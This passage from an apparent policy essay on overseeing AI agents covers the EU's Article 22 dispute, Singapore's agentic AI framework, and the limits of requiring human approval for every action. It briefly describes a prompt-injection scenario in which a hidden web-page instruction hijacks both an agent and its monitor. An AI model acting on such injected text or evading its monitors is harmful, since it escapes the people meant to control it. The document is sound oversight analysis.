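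The European Commission has proposed a change to Article 22. EDRi (2026), the digital rights network, objects that it would turn the article from a prohibition with limited exceptions into a weaker provision. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early compromise text among the member states appears to have dropped that change. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) described the member states' later compromise in June as it moved to the European Parliament. The existing wording stays in force unless the member states and the Parliament agree to replace it.

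#### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. Unlike the two EU laws, it deals specifically with agents, and it is voluntary. It advises organisations to restrict an agent's tools and access before using it, to divide responsibilities clearly among the people and companies involved, and to define checkpoints at which a person must approve high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as making a payment or permanently deleting data.

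This is episodic supervision by design. The framework also warns that people come to trust a system that has worked well. It advises organisations to train their approvers and check regularly that human oversight still works, so a nominal approval would fall short of it. Ignoring the framework itself carries no penalty, but an organisation is still subject to Singapore's ordinary laws if its agent does harm.

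### Whether every action should need approval

All three sets of rules leave room for unwatched work, and a critic could argue that they should not. If a person had to approve every action, an injured party would always have someone to ask. The rule would be simple to write and to inspect. It would also slow agents to a pace that people can follow, which some would count as a benefit because an organisation could not run more agents than its staff could supervise.

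A weakness in automatic checks is another reason for human approval. Shavit and colleagues point out that a malicious instruction hidden in a web page could hijack the agent, then hijack the monitoring system when it reads the same page. A person is unlikely to fail in the same way at the same moment. Some people also hold that certain decisions, such as whether to refuse someone a loan, should involve human judgement even if a machine makes fewer mistakes.

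However, requiring people to approve every action would provide much less protection than it appears to, because they approve so many dangerous commands. It would most help an organisation that wants someone else to blame. Records would show that a junior employee had permitted each harmful action, while the people who gave her hundreds of prompts an hour could say they had complied with the law. Approving actions one at a time would not have revealed the pattern in the research leader's refusals either. Many people would also evade the rule, judging by how many Claude Code users had already turned off its approval prompts.

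The rule would also spread a supervisor's attention too evenly. If she spends 15 seconds on each of 300 commands, she spends 75 minutes in all. Perhaps three of those commands are irreversible. If she spent the 75 minutes on only those three, she would have 25 minutes for each, enough to open the folder, ask its owner and look for a backup.

The argument for requiring approval is therefore strong for actions that are irreversible, that affect people who never agreed to the agent's involvement, or that decide something important about a person's life, but weak for other actions. Even where approval is mandatory, a signature is poor evidence that anyone examined the request. Shavit and colleagues raise the possibility of minimum review times, which would prevent instant approval, though a supervisor can wait without reading. A legislator could also require the deployer to plant harmless test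 errors among the requests and report what share its reviewers catch. A low share would count against the organisation that designed the reviewers' work, and it would be known before an accident.
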